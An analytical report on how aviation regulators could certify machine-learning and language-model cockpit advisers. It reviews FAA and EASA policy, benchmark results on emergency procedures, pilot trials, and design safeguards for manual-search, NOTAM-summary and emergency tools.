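For a new project, the applicant and the FAA use an issue paper, a document that records a certification problem and how the applicant will resolve it. The best-documented example is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude for a flight. Collins used a small neural network to replace a calculation that needed a lot of computing power. The function is level D because it only recommends an altitude to the pilot.

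Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, its ODD, its training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders. Being a small part of a larger program did not exempt the network from any of the normal assurance requirements.

Collins sensibly chose an easy case. A conventional calculation already existed, so the company's engineers could presumably produce as many correct answers as they needed to check the network against. There is no equivalent formula for predicting whether a crew will fly an unstable approach. The Collins method may therefore work well for other networks that imitate known calculations, but much less well for networks that predict what people will do.

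The FAA also supports research into other methods. In a 2026 report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Under this approach, the applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended and that any parts not needed for that behaviour can't cause unacceptable harm. The last point is the hardest to show for a neural network because engineers can't identify which parts serve only the intended behaviour.

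### The joint standard

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a common standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft follows a W-shaped process, as EASA's guidance does. If the FAA and EASA both accepted the standard, a company could prepare one set of evidence for both agencies, as it now does with DO-178C.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, reported that the committee had scheduled the first edition of the standard for mid-2026 but had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rules. It also wanted the standard to cover air traffic management and draw on a wide range of industry experience.

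The FAA's objection was more basic. It thought the draft concentrated too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence:

| Characteristic | Question for the approach predictor |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outputs match the labelled approaches? |
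| Behaviour | What does it do inside its ODD, and what does it do outside? |
| Expected error | How often will it be wrong in use? |
| Confidence | How sure are the engineers of that figure? |
| Sensitivity | Does a one-knot change in speed reverse the prediction? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all the valid inputs? |

The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a poor model. But the test margins worked out above show why testing the finished model isn't enough either, at least for serious failures. DO-178C relies on evidence about the process for the same reason. A good standard would need evidence about both the process and the finished model, and the two agencies seem to agree on this more than their criticisms of the draft suggest.

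### Has either agency approved an adviser?

The issue paper settled how Collins could show compliance, but it did not approve a product. Collins would still need the usual equipment and installation approvals.

In Europe, several manufacturers have applied to certify AI systems under special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that the first approval might go to a system that warns of runway overruns, followed by one that detects traffic.

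More ambitious advisers are at the demonstration stage. In September 2026 EASA held a competition for AI systems and chose ten finalists from 50 entries. One of them, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainties when making a decision. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the system's reasoning. The competition did not test either claim to a certification standard, and conference visitors chose the medal winners by vote.

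### What critics say about the two approaches

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A general framework, then rules for each area | Individual projects, then wider guidance |
| Current means | Concept papers and special conditions | Issue papers |
| Main emphasis | The learning process, the ODD and the human role | The finished model's measured characteristics |
| Learning in service | Not allowed in safety-related systems | A research topic that may need new rules |
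| Wider ethical questions | Included | Outside the Roadmap |

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks EASA may go too far. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could give AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. This objection applies more to Level 2 than to advisers. But the association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach a decision. Taken literally, that criterion would exclude most neural networks, including the one that suggests a cruising altitude.

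The association's more specific warning is harder to dismiss. It says that a model that has reached the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) may produce an unfounded answer without alerting the crew. The association also wants airlines and manufacturers to use pilots' flight data only with the pilots' collective consent. An approach predictor can't be trained without such data, so a dispute over consent could leave engineers without some of the records they need.

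Others worry that approval will be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. He advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. EASA replies to this kind of criticism that low-risk uses can move faster because the framework scales the work to the risk.

The FAA's approach lets companies start real projects sooner. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique it uses. The drawback of the FAA's approach is that each issue paper answers one applicant's question. The FAA admits in the Roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to selling these systems. After EASA published its proposal, the US consultancy JDA Solutions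 called for immediate FAA action in *Does EASA’s AI Initiative require immediate FAA Response*.

Manufacturers mostly want to avoid doing the approval work twice, once for each agency. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the safety agreement under which the US and EU accept each other's findings. Until that happens, they advise companies to build machine-learning parts that can meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter.

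The developer of the approach predictor therefore needs to keep full records from the first day of data collection. It can test the finished model later to answer the FAA's questions, but if it has kept only the model, it may be unable to reconstruct the training history that EASA wants. A company that bought its model may never have had that history.

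## Tests of language models as cockpit advisers

A company that wants to build a cockpit adviser quickly will probably buy a language model rather than train one. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can respond in ordinary sentences to questions about situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also produce fluent, detailed statements that are false, called hallucinations. Some researchers have scored models without pilots, using simulated emergencies or recorded flights. Others have had pilots use advisers in simulators and, more recently, in an aircraft.

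### How a language-model adviser works

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe a complete adviser that they built at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320neo. It works in five steps:

1. Before any flight, a program converts the aircraft's manuals and relevant FAA documents into text, cuts the text into short overlapping passages, and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
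2. When a master warning or caution goes off, or the pilot asks a question, the adviser collects the flight data, the aircraft's fault messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports.
3. It searches the stored passages and selects the ten that best match the situation.
4. It sends the passages and the live data to a language model, GPT-4o, with an instruction to be concise.
5. The answer appears as text in a small window, where the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

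Steps 3 and 4 are called retrieval-augmented generation. They reduce hallucinations because the model can work from the manual's words. However, the search may still miss the relevant passage, or the model may find the right passage but drop a step or a condition when rephrasing it.

The designers can replace GPT-4o with another model without rebuilding the rest of the system, but test results for GPT-4o may not hold for the new model.

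### AeroCopilotBench: emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can carry out emergency procedures from start to finish. The model works in a software cockpit with no pictures or flight controls, where it reads instruments and sets switches by sending commands. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft, describes the problem at the start and then leaves the model to deal with it.

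The software extinguishes a fire only after the model has completed the necessary steps, and the model must then read the warning panel to find out whether the steps worked. The model receives no message when it breaks a safety rule.

The researchers took 12 emergency procedures from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. The procedures cover engine failures, engine and electrical fires, a landing without power, electrical charging faults, a propeller turning too fast, and landing gear that will not extend normally. They turned these into 73 tasks by changing details such as which engine had failed.

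A run must pass a "safety gate" to succeed. The model must leave every required control and system in the right state without breaking any of the task's safety rules. A run that breaks a rule fails even if the model later corrects the violation. The 73 tasks have 259 rules in total. One forbids opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out, and another forbids shutting down the working engine, the mistake the Kegworth crew made.

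Twelve models attempted each task three times, making 2,628 runs. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Successful runs | Runs with no safety violation | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
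| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.6-sol, from OpenAI, broke a safety rule in only six of its 219 runs. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs across all models, the model achieved the critical results but left other items unfinished. In almost a third, it missed at least one critical result, and in 20 runs it finished the task but broke a safety rule. The benchmark treats all unfinished items alike, although some would matter much more than others on a real flight.

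### Convincing reasons for wrong actions

The electrical fire in the Cessna was one of the hardest procedures. Nine of the 12 models failed every run, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 47% of its runs. In one failed run, deepseek-v4-pro wrote that the standby battery was normally armed and left it that way, so the fire kept burning and the warning stayed on. The model wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", an explanation that a busy pilot might well have accepted. It then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the run.

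Models also applied general knowledge that did not suit the aircraft. The handbook procedure for an engine fire in the Piper includes opening the cowl flap, which controls airflow through the engine compartment. The researchers studied the reasoning of four models, and three of them closed the flap to starve the fire of oxygen. GPT-5.6-sol, which was not among the four, succeeded in all six runs with a Cessna engine fire but in only one of 12 with a Piper engine fire.

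The researchers read all 557 failed runs from the four models. In 54% of them, the model skipped a step that it had carried out in another run of the same procedure, or undid a correct setting, without giving a reason. In 39%, it gave a reason for doing something that contradicted the handbook.

Better models seem to reduce failures with no visible reason faster than failures with a stated reason. The weakest of the four models had 526 failed items with no visible reason and the strongest had 114, but the number with a stated reason varied only between 117 and 164. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks from procedures where several models gave the same mistaken reasons, compared with 80% on 20 comparison tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, so 72.6% is not the current limit. However, an authority should not assume that a higher overall score means fewer plausible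 mistakes.

A newer version of a model can also be worse at a given procedure. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 92% of its runs with an engine failure and shutdown in the Piper, while its successor, GLM-5.2, succeeded in 36%. An airline that installed the update because of its general reputation could make the adviser worse in the emergency for which it had tested the old version.

### What the benchmark can show an authority

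The benchmark's records are unusually good for this field. Every rule refers to a handbook clause, and an auditor can replay each run command by command. The simulated cockpit responds the same way to the same commands, so any variation between runs comes from the model.

In 31% of the combinations of model and task, the model passed some of its three attempts and failed others. GPT-5.6-sol passed all three attempts on 53% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 72.6% on every task, it would have done so on only about 38% (0.726³). Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a developer could identify and exclude from the tool's intended function. But three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that fails a task half the time will still pass three attempts in a row one time in eight.

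The scores do not measure how good an adviser would be. The models had to recall the procedures from training, without the handbook text that an adviser like LeRAAT would retrieve, so they may have done worse than a finished product would. But the handbooks are public and may have been in the training data, which is less likely for an airline's own manuals. The models also operated the switches themselves, whereas a pilot given the same output as advice might notice a missing step or might follow the incomplete advice. The benchmark limited the number of turns a model could take but not the time, and in an engine failure just after take-off, a correct answer can come too late.

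The researchers also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions. They answered 74% to 89% correctly, but succeeded in only 12% to 59% of the emergency runs. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about as well as deepseek-v4-pro on the questions, but did less than half as well in the emergency runs. A developer who gives an authority good exam results has therefore provided little evidence of how the model handles a procedure.

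### PilotBench: predicting the flight path

An adviser that warns of a bad approach has to estimate where the aircraft is going. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 41 language models, using 708 segments of real flights by two types of light aircraft. Each model received recent flight data and had to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude. The flights were circuits around an airfield, and the researchers divided them into nine phases, from the initial climb to the final approach.

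In a separate comparison of nine set-ups, the conventional forecasting program FlightPatchNet had an average error of 7.01, while the language models' errors ranged from 11.28 to 13.59. The gap widened when the aircraft was changing height and speed together. In the climb and on approach, the language models' errors rose above 13, while FlightPatchNet's stayed below 8. Telling a model to reason through the physics first reduced safety violations by about a quarter. The researchers recommend combining a language model that interprets what people want with a specialised program that does the forecasting.

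That is sensible advice, but the scores are hard to use for certification. The study gives the error without a unit, so readers cannot convert an error of 7 into feet or knots. Also, 40% of the overall score out of 100 depends on whether the model filled in the required fields, gave valid values and used the right format. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, gave valid values only 0.7% of the time but scored 70 out of 100 on this part because its answers were complete and correctly laid out.

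The researchers nevertheless match total scores of 90 or more to RNP 0.1, a navigation standard that requires an aircraft to stay within a tenth of a nautical mile of its intended track for 95% of the flight time. Because the score rewards layout, it cannot show that level of accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, were also older than the best ones in AeroCopilotBench, so the results are less informative about current models.

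### Three professional pilots, then 24 in a Learjet

Three professional pilots tested LeRAAT, a language-model adviser, by flying two emergencies in a desktop flight simulator. In the first, fuel was draining unevenly on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The adviser identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the adviser recommended landing because more systems might fail if the crew delayed.

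All three pilots valued the help with choosing an airport. They also wanted to speak to the adviser instead of typing, a serious criticism of a tool for emergencies. Pilots who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but with only three people, the difference could easily be due to the pilots rather than the adviser.

The adviser also lacked notices about closed runways and similar hazards, so it could have ranked a closed airport first. Schlichting and colleagues rely partly on the pilot's final authority to guard against such errors, but the automation bias experiments suggest that this safeguard is weak.

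The same Stanford laboratory has since tested an assistant in real flights. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant on an iPad and once without it. The team wanted to measure the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures, and was still analysing the results in January 2026. By then it had also built a new version of the assistant that speaks and can interpret images.

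The Learjet trial is much stronger evidence than the simulator sessions because it included a comparison, more pilots and the distractions of a real aircraft. But test pilots specialise in evaluating unfamiliar equipment, so they may be more suspicious of it than airline crews.

### More errors than with a paper checklist

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured errors directly in *AdaptiveCoPilot*. Eight licensed pilots completed part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. The system estimated each pilot's mental workload from forehead sensors, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, used the estimate to select guidance as text, speech or a virtual hand pointing at the next control. For comparison, each pilot also worked with the paper checklist alone and with guidance in a randomly chosen form.

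Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the paper checklist than with the adaptive guidance, a statistically significant difference. Random guidance produced about as many errors as adaptive guidance. According to the abstract, the adaptive system reduced completion times, but the analysis found no significant difference. The system did more often keep pilots' working memory in the range the researchers consider best, and the researchers suggest that pilots became complacent.

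Yet most of the pilots liked the adviser. One said it was "like it knew what I needed right at that moment". An authority would have judged it more favourably from interviews than from a count of errors.

The study provides little evidence about whether a language model gives correct advice, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and Phi-3 mainly adapted their presentation. The model also confused the workload categories for attention and perception, which a newer model might handle better. Only one of the eight pilots flew Black Hawks, and four had never used virtual reality, so the unfamiliar cockpit may have caused some errors. Preflight checks on the ground also differ greatly from an emergency in the air.

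### Planting wrong advice

None of these three accounts describes a test in which researchers deliberately gave pilots wrong advice to see whether they would catch it. An authority would need the results of such a test more than any other if the developer wanted credit for the crew's checks.

The number of pilots would matter even if the trial went perfectly. Suppose that each pilot receives one wrong recommendation and that every pilot catches it. With *n* pilots, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

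1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Pilots, all of whom catch the error | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |

A realistic trial that planted several errors per pilot to collect more data would spread them over months of simulator sessions, because pilots who have caught one wrong answer will look harder for the next.

Researchers should also record what pilots look at. Eye tracking could reveal whether a pilot looked at the instruments before accepting advice, even when the advice was correct. The European JARVIS project, described in CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, used eye tracking while pilots flew a simulator with a digital assistant called AIR-DA, and also recorded their decisions, workload and trust. The project is studying flights with one pilot at the controls, where no colleague could cross-check the assistant.

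### Tools that crews and airlines already use

The simplest tools search manuals. In April 2024 the Swedish company Web Manuals announced Amelia AI, which summarises relevant passages from an operator's documents and gives references so that users can check the answer (AIN's *New AI Search Tool Scans Flight Manuals for Pilots*, 2024). Aviation Week's *Web Manuals Says New AI Tool Can Help Increase Safety* describes growing use of Amelia as preparation for a future rollout to pilots. In October 2024 the aircraft management company Axis Aviation added a similar search, with page references, to its crew app (AIN's *Axis Adds AI Search Tool to Flight Crew Support App*, 2024).

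References make a summary easier to check but do not guarantee that it is correct. For one charging fault, the Cessna handbook tells pilots to switch off the second group of avionics unless they are in cloud. A summary that left out this exception would give a pilot in cloud the wrong advice, even if it cited the right page. Someone preparing a flight at a desk has time to open the page and notice the omission.

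Other companies are starting with work on the ground. In October 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight launched AI agents that will first handle crew scheduling and disruptions (Ryan, 2026, *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*). The company plans hundreds of agents and promises reasoning from certified data and decisions that users can audit (Daleo, 2026, *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*). Certified data removes one source of error, but an agent can still draw wrong conclusions from it.

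Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026 (Airbus, 2026). They are considering, and in some cases have begun, work on automating technical documents, supporting engineers and running models on board aircraft. Airbus's example of on-board use is automatic object recognition, which could help crews notice hazards. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) also lists pilot assistance as a target.

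Skyryse, a US company that automates flight controls, has announced an assistant for use during flight. According to AVweb's *Skyryse Launches Skylar AI Flight Assistant*, it continuously monitors air traffic control and weather broadcasts and helps with communications from preflight planning to shutdown. If such an assistant mishears an altitude, the pilot may have only a few seconds to check it against the radio call.

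## Applying the rules to a language-model adviser

A company could describe all three of the following products as advisory. A manual finder quotes passages from the airline's operations manual. A briefing summariser condenses notices and weather reports before departure. An emergency assistant recommends actions after something fails in flight. The manual finder and the summariser would run on the crew's tablets, and the emergency assistant would run on equipment installed in the aircraft.

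No finished rule specifically addresses language models. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA classed them as hybrid AI, which combines several techniques, and left that category for later issues. By mefby's account, the draft of Issue 3 covers them, but EASA's announcement of the draft mentions only reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as examples of the added techniques. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 also leaves generative AI for a future extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In the United States, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's employees and contractors.

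The ordinary rules for tablets and installed equipment therefore apply. The approval routes in the table below come from those rules, but the severity grades, AI levels and outcomes are inferences that neither agency has confirmed.

| | Manual finder | Briefing summariser | Emergency assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Find and quote passages of the operations manual | Condense notices and weather before departure | Recommend actions after a failure |
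| Worst misleading output | A genuine passage for the wrong aircraft, or one without its exception | A summary that omits a runway closure | Advice to shut down the working engine |
| Likely severity | Minor | Minor if crews also read the originals, otherwise probably worse | Hazardous or catastrophic |
| Approval route | Tablet rules | Tablet rules | Airworthiness approval |
| EASA AI level | 1A | 1A, or 1B if it suggests a plan | 1B |
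| Procedure needed | Read the whole section before acting on it | Read the original notices | Confirm on the instruments before any irreversible action |
| Probable outcome | Accepted | Accepted beside the originals | Not approved in this form |

### A tool that quotes the manual

The FAA's list of Type B applications includes programs that display flight operations manuals and company procedures, but it does not include a program that selects the passage that answers a pilot's question. An airline could add that feature to its manual viewer as an ordinary update, without FAA review, only if training, procedures and use stayed much the same, and crews who type questions instead of turning to a chapter are arguably using the manual differently. In Europe, the standard entry for manual browsers excludes novel forms of crew interaction, so the operator itself would probably have to classify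 the tool.

There is a good case for a minor grade if the tool only quotes the manual. Conventional software can compare each passage on the screen with the stored manual, character by character, and block anything that does not match. The language model then only selects text, so an invented rule cannot reach the crew.

The tool can still select the wrong text. A pilot who asks about the minimum visibility for take-off may get a genuine paragraph that applies to another aircraft type, or one whose exception is on the next page. Displaying the whole section, with its heading, aircraft type and revision date, makes both mistakes easier to see. If the search finds nothing, the tool should report only that and then offer the table of contents, because a pilot may take an empty result to mean that the manual has no rule on the subject.

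Quoting the visibility rule is probably Level 1A. Answering "yes, you can depart" would help the pilot choose an action, which is Level 1B. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

The airline would also have to decide what crews can search in flight. European rules exclude tablet applications that crews may use to manage critical systems after a failure. The safest reading is that the finder should not search the emergency chapters once the aircraft is moving, and crews should use their usual checklists instead. With that restriction, both agencies could probably accept the finder under their existing rules. The airline's tests should include the vague, misspelled and incomplete questions that pilots type.

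### A tool that summarises notices and weather

NOTAMs are short, heavily abbreviated notices about closed runways, broken lights, cranes and similar matters, and one flight's briefing may contain dozens. Two products already summarise them. Jeppesen ForeFlight's ClearNOTAMs writes a plain-English version that pilots can view beside the original, according to AVBrief's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds AI-Decoded NOTAMs Feature*. The Weather Company's Smart NOTAMs also uses a language model, and AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit* reports that the company logs every request and can trace each summary to its source notices.

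Crews sometimes miss notices in long briefings. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and climbed away just in time. The parallel runway was closed that night, and the crew's briefing package included a notice of the closure, but the pilots did not recall it during the approach. A summary that put the closure at the top might have helped.

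The FAA lists notices and weather information as Type B. Its circular also suggests that the pilot in command become familiar with all available information about the flight, including the appropriate notices. A pilot who read only a summary would not be familiar with all of it, so the minor grade depends on crews having and reading the originals.

Without the originals, a minor grade is hard to defend, because an omission could reduce safety margins more than slightly. For example, the summary might leave out that the only long runway at a flight's alternate airport closes at 22:00. The crew could then divert there at 22:30 with little spare fuel and learn of the closure from the controller.

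Tracing each sentence in a summary to a source notice catches invented statements but not omitted notices. The Weather Company evaluates its summaries on measures such as relevance and conciseness, and a summary can become more concise by omitting information. A developer should also measure how often summaries leave out important notices.

International notices carry a coded line in which, for example, the letters MRLC mean that a runway is closed. A simple conventional program can find those letters and always display in full any such notice for the departure, destination or alternate airport, whatever the language model writes. It can also list every notice that the summary does not cover. Neither check helps if the issuer chose the wrong code, or if the vital detail is in the free text of a notice that the summary mentions only vaguely.

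Sorting the notices is safer than summarising them. A tool that moves the closure to the top of the list and keeps the other 59 notices below it can still rank them badly, but it cannot leave any out.

The weather part needs similar limits. The summary should give the time of each report, because a fluent paragraph can make a three-hour-old observation sound current. If crews update the summary in flight, they should use it only for strategic planning, as they would other weather information sent by data link. If the tool recommended carrying more fuel, it would move from Level 1A to Level 1B.

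With these limits, both agencies could plausibly accept the summariser as an aid. An airline that wanted it to replace the original notices would have to argue for a minor grade on much weaker grounds.

### When someone checks every output

In September 2026 EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its job. If an organisation relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

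This principle concerns tools used by approved organisations, such as manufacturers and maintenance companies, and does not exempt cockpit software. If engineers checked every suggestion, it might cover the language-model troubleshooting assistant that Lufthansa Group has investigated and presented at an EASA event. It might also cover a summariser that an airline's office staff use to prepare briefings, although EASA does not give that example.

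The same reasoning is difficult to apply to pilots because checking a summary "fully and independently" means reading all the original notices. If a briefing has 60 notices and each takes ten seconds to read, the crew need ten minutes for the originals. A summary that takes another minute to read brings the total to 11 minutes. The summary may still help the crew remember what they read, but it saves time only if they do not check all of it.

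The manual finder does not have this problem, because finding a paragraph in a thousand pages is slow but reading it takes seconds. A language model is easiest to justify for tasks like this, where checking the answer is much quicker than producing it.

A second language model is unlikely to count as the independent check. According to 120magl, EASA's 2025 proposal excludes AI verification tools that have no independent human check.

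### An installed assistant for emergencies

An emergency assistant is appealing because it is fast. Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Tests AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload* reports that the Stanford tablet assistant flown in a Learjet gave guidance within seconds by scanning checklists and procedures that take minutes to search by hand. An installed version could also read the aircraft's sensors, so the crew would not have to describe the problem.

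The adviser's intended function might be to identify the failure, recommend the next action and show the evidence, with the crew confirming each irreversible step. The pilots would still make every decision, so it would be Level 1B. Like the engine aid in the earlier example, it could name the wrong engine, so the manufacturer would start from development assurance level B or A.

EASA's initial policy does not accept machine-learning items at either level. It sets a stricter limit, level D, for unsupervised learning. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so EASA might start from that limit, although Issue 2 does not settle the question. If EASA still counts language models as hybrid AI, its 2025 proposal to exclude hybrid AI with a high safety impact would also cover the emergency assistant.

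The FAA has no equivalent published ban. A manufacturer could propose a method of compliance and ask the agency to agree to it in an issue paper. But the agency's accepted example is a small level D network that reproduces a known calculation. A purchased language model that advises on engine fires is very different, and its buyer usually cannot supply the development evidence that level B requires. Both agencies would probably refuse to approve one today.

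A manufacturer could redesign the product so that less depends on the language model. MAA (2025), a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, points out that system design choices can make an AI component less critical. It also recommends that early applications use fixed models within a defined domain. In the emergency assistant, the aircraft's conventional alerting system could identify the failure and select the approved checklist. The language model could then find related pages, such as those on how the failure affects landing. A conventional monitor could block any text that names an engine the sensors do not show as faulty.

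That version has a better chance of approval, but it loses most of what made the product attractive. It would handle only failures for which engineers had already written detection rules and checklists. A flexible adviser might help most with unusual combinations of faults, but the conventional software has no answer for comparison in those cases.

Moving the original assistant to a tablet would not solve the problem either. The European exclusion that limits the manual finder would rule out the assistant, and in the US the developer would have to persuade the FAA that wrong emergency advice is a minor failure.

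### Questions that nobody listed in advance

Applicants have to describe what their tool is for, and EASA suggests that authorities also ask what it should not be used for. Both questions are easy to answer for a take-off calculator, which has a fixed set of input boxes. They are harder to answer for a language model because it accepts any sentence. For example, a crew can ask a tool meant for finding passages in manuals about hotel allowances or about smoke in the cabin.

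Designers can limit this by offering menus instead of free text, refusing questions outside the tool's scope, or disabling the tool in certain phases of flight. Disabling it is the most reliable method, because conventional software can detect that the aircraft is moving. Refusing questions depends on the tool recognising what the pilot means. For example, "How long can we run with high vibration?" could be a question about a maintenance limit or a request for help from a crew with a failing engine.

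An adviser that refuses too often also creates a risk, because pilots who find the approved tool useless may turn to the general chatbot on their own phone. iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?* notes that many pilots already use general-purpose AI models every day. An airline can prohibit that in the cockpit, but it will have trouble detecting it.

### Fluent mistakes and changing answers

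Under the FAA's circular, a tablet should be able to alert the crew to probable failures. Conventional programs often fail visibly, with an error code, a blank field or an absurd number. When a language model makes an error, it usually still produces a complete sentence, and no fault message appears because the software has not failed in the ordinary sense.

AviationPros' *Turning Data Into Decisions*, which makes the case for AI in private flying, concedes that language models can generate confident, well-structured output that is wrong, and calls for design and oversight to manage the risk. The best single safeguard is for the adviser to quote its source so the pilot can check the answer. A confidence score is less useful unless tests show that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time on the airline's own questions.

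A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it often chooses among likely words partly at random. A developer can switch off the randomness, but small numerical differences on shared servers may still change the answer, and two pilots will rarely word a question identically. EASA already requires performance calculators to give identical answers to identical inputs. A language model may fail that requirement even when both of its answers are acceptable.

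Having two pilots ask the model the same question separately catches fewer errors if some faults affect both answers. Suppose a model answers 2% of questions wrongly, an invented figure. If the errors were independent, both pilots would get a wrong answer only 0.04% of the time (0.02²). But if half the errors came from a lasting fault, such as a badly indexed page, that spoiled the answers to the same questions every time, both pilots would get a wrong answer about 1% of the time. Asking twice would then catch only about half of the errors, and the rest would look more convincing because the pilots agreed.

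### Models that change after approval

An airline can control and test each version of an application that runs on the tablet. But if the application sends questions to a model on a supplier's server, the supplier can replace the model without changing the version number the pilot sees.

Smaller changes matter too. The Weather Company continuously refines its model's instructions to handle unusual cases and make summaries clearer. That is sensible for a consumer product, but each refinement could alter summaries that an airline has already tested.

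EASA is stricter about systems that need its approval. Issue 2 covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval, and EASA told Halldale that later updates should go through controlled, documented changes. A language-model supplier can meet the frozen-model condition by guaranteeing access to a fixed version, or the airline can run a downloadable model on its own computers and record which file it is using.

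The tool can change even if the airline freezes the model version. After a revision to the operations manual, the same question may retrieve a different passage. The supplier may also withdraw the old model or have to correct a security fault. The airline needs to repeat its tests after each change, because performance can fall. In the emergency benchmark, a newer model did much worse than its predecessor at one procedure. A set of several hundred past questions with known answers would make repeat testing practical, if the airline withheld some of them from the supplier.

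### Figures that come from nowhere

A pilot may ask the manual finder or the summariser for the landing distance on a wet runway. A language model can produce "1,850 metres" without looking it up or calculating it. The FAA requires figures from performance applications to be traceable to the approved flight manual, and nobody can trace this one, even if it is right. The method also breaks the ban on extrapolation, because nobody can show that the figure falls within the data.

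The remedy is to keep all calculations in conventional software. The language model can recognise the request and open the approved calculator, which displays the result directly. The model should not retype the figure in a sentence, because it could change a digit.

The inputs are then the weak point. If the pilot mentions heavy rain and the model selects "dry", the calculator will give the correct distance for the wrong runway condition. Suppose the approved distances are 1,500 metres dry and 1,900 metres wet. The crew would see a fully traceable figure of 1,500 metres and might not think to check the runway condition. Pilots should therefore enter or confirm each input themselves. This makes the language model little more than a shortcut to the calculator, which is probably all it should be for this task.

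### Can a procedure oblige crews to follow the advice?

An airline can write a standard operating procedure that tells pilots to follow an adviser or to verify it. The choice affects what the applicant can claim about severity:

| Procedure | Effect on the grade | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice at once | The grade reflects the full effect of wrong advice | The advice is reliable enough for that grade |
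| Verify it before acting | The grade may be lower | Crews can detect wrong advice in time and will do so |
| Use it at the crew's discretion | Little basis for a lower grade | How crews will use it in practice |

Crews have to follow TCAS, but its small set of instructions comes from logic that specialists have tested in very large numbers of encounters. No such test evidence exists for an open-ended language model. Requiring crews to follow one would also remove the main argument for a minor grade. If an airline told its crews to rely on the briefing summary, an omitted closure would have its full effect on the flight, and the tool would probably no longer qualify as Type B.

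A duty to verify works only if the procedure specifies what to check against. "Before shutting down an engine, both pilots shall identify it from the engine instruments" is a step that crews can perform and examiners can test, whereas "Pilots shall verify all AI output" is too vague. The airline could require such checks only for irreversible actions, such as cutting off fuel, and let crews accept harmless suggestions more freely. It would then need to be sure it had a complete list of those actions.

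The procedure must also specify what the crew follows when the adviser conflicts with other guidance. Contradictory manuals contributed to the Überlingen collision, and an adviser adds another source of advice to the cockpit. For a language model, the rule can simply be that the approved checklist takes priority and the flight manual's limitations still apply, whatever the model recommends.

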